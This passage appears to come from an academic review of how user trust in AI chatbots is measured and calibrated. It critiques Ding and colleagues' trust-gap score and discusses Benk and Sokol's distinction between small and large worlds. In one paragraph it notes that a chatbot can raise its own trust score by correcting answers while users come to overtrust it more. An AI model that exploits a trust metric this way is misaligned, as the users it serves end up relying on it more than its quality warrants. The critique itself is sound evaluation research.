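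A participant would have had to average about 6.6 out of 7 to match the chatbot's starting score. Yet participants were well disposed towards the chatbot, and their intention to trust it averaged 5.0. The questionnaire was also partly scored in the wrong direction, because greater concern about privacy raised the score. If the chatbot's starting score had been 0.70, perhaps because that was its success rate on similar tasks, the average participant would have counted as well calibrated. Instead, participants' trust appeared too low, which called for a message telling users that they could rely on the system.

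The chatbot's score could also change for reasons unrelated to measured quality. In six cases where the participant seemed to trust the chatbot too much, the hidden researcher had it correct an answer. The gap narrowed every time because the researcher recorded each correction as evidence of trustworthiness, which raised the chatbot's score. The participant's trust also rose in three of the six cases. Ding and colleagues tentatively recommend corrections for excessive trust based on these cases, but a system that can raise its own score by correcting itself can close the gap while users trust it more than before. Their other recommendations are sounder. They would start the chatbot's score from its performance on the type of task involved, or leave the user's calibration undefined until there is enough evidence, and keep a record of what caused each score to change. For the running example's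 objectives, it is simpler to ask users for the probability that an answer is right and compare this with the share of answers that are right.

Benk and Sokol (October 2026) borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, in which someone can list the options and their possible results, and large worlds, in which even the goals may be unclear. They accept that calibration is useful in small worlds. In large ones, they argue, the hard part is deciding what the problem is, and a measure of trust covers only whether to delegate the choice to an AI. Instead of delegating, someone unsure whether to change careers could set a rule, take small steps or put off the decision, and an AI might help most by comparing these approaches.

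Benk and Sokol apply this objection to Guo and colleagues, whose benchmark assumes that the value of every outcome is known. It applies equally to a fixed list of tasks and a performance floor, since both require someone to mark the answers. The objection limits where a trust objective can work, but it doesn't show that one fails on contracts, forms or exam questions, and Benk and Sokol admit that judging the quality of a decision process is difficult too. The objection does expose a risk for general assistants, because if the list contains only tasks that someone can mark, the objective doesn't reward the system for being careful with the rest, which may include the decisions that matter most to the user.
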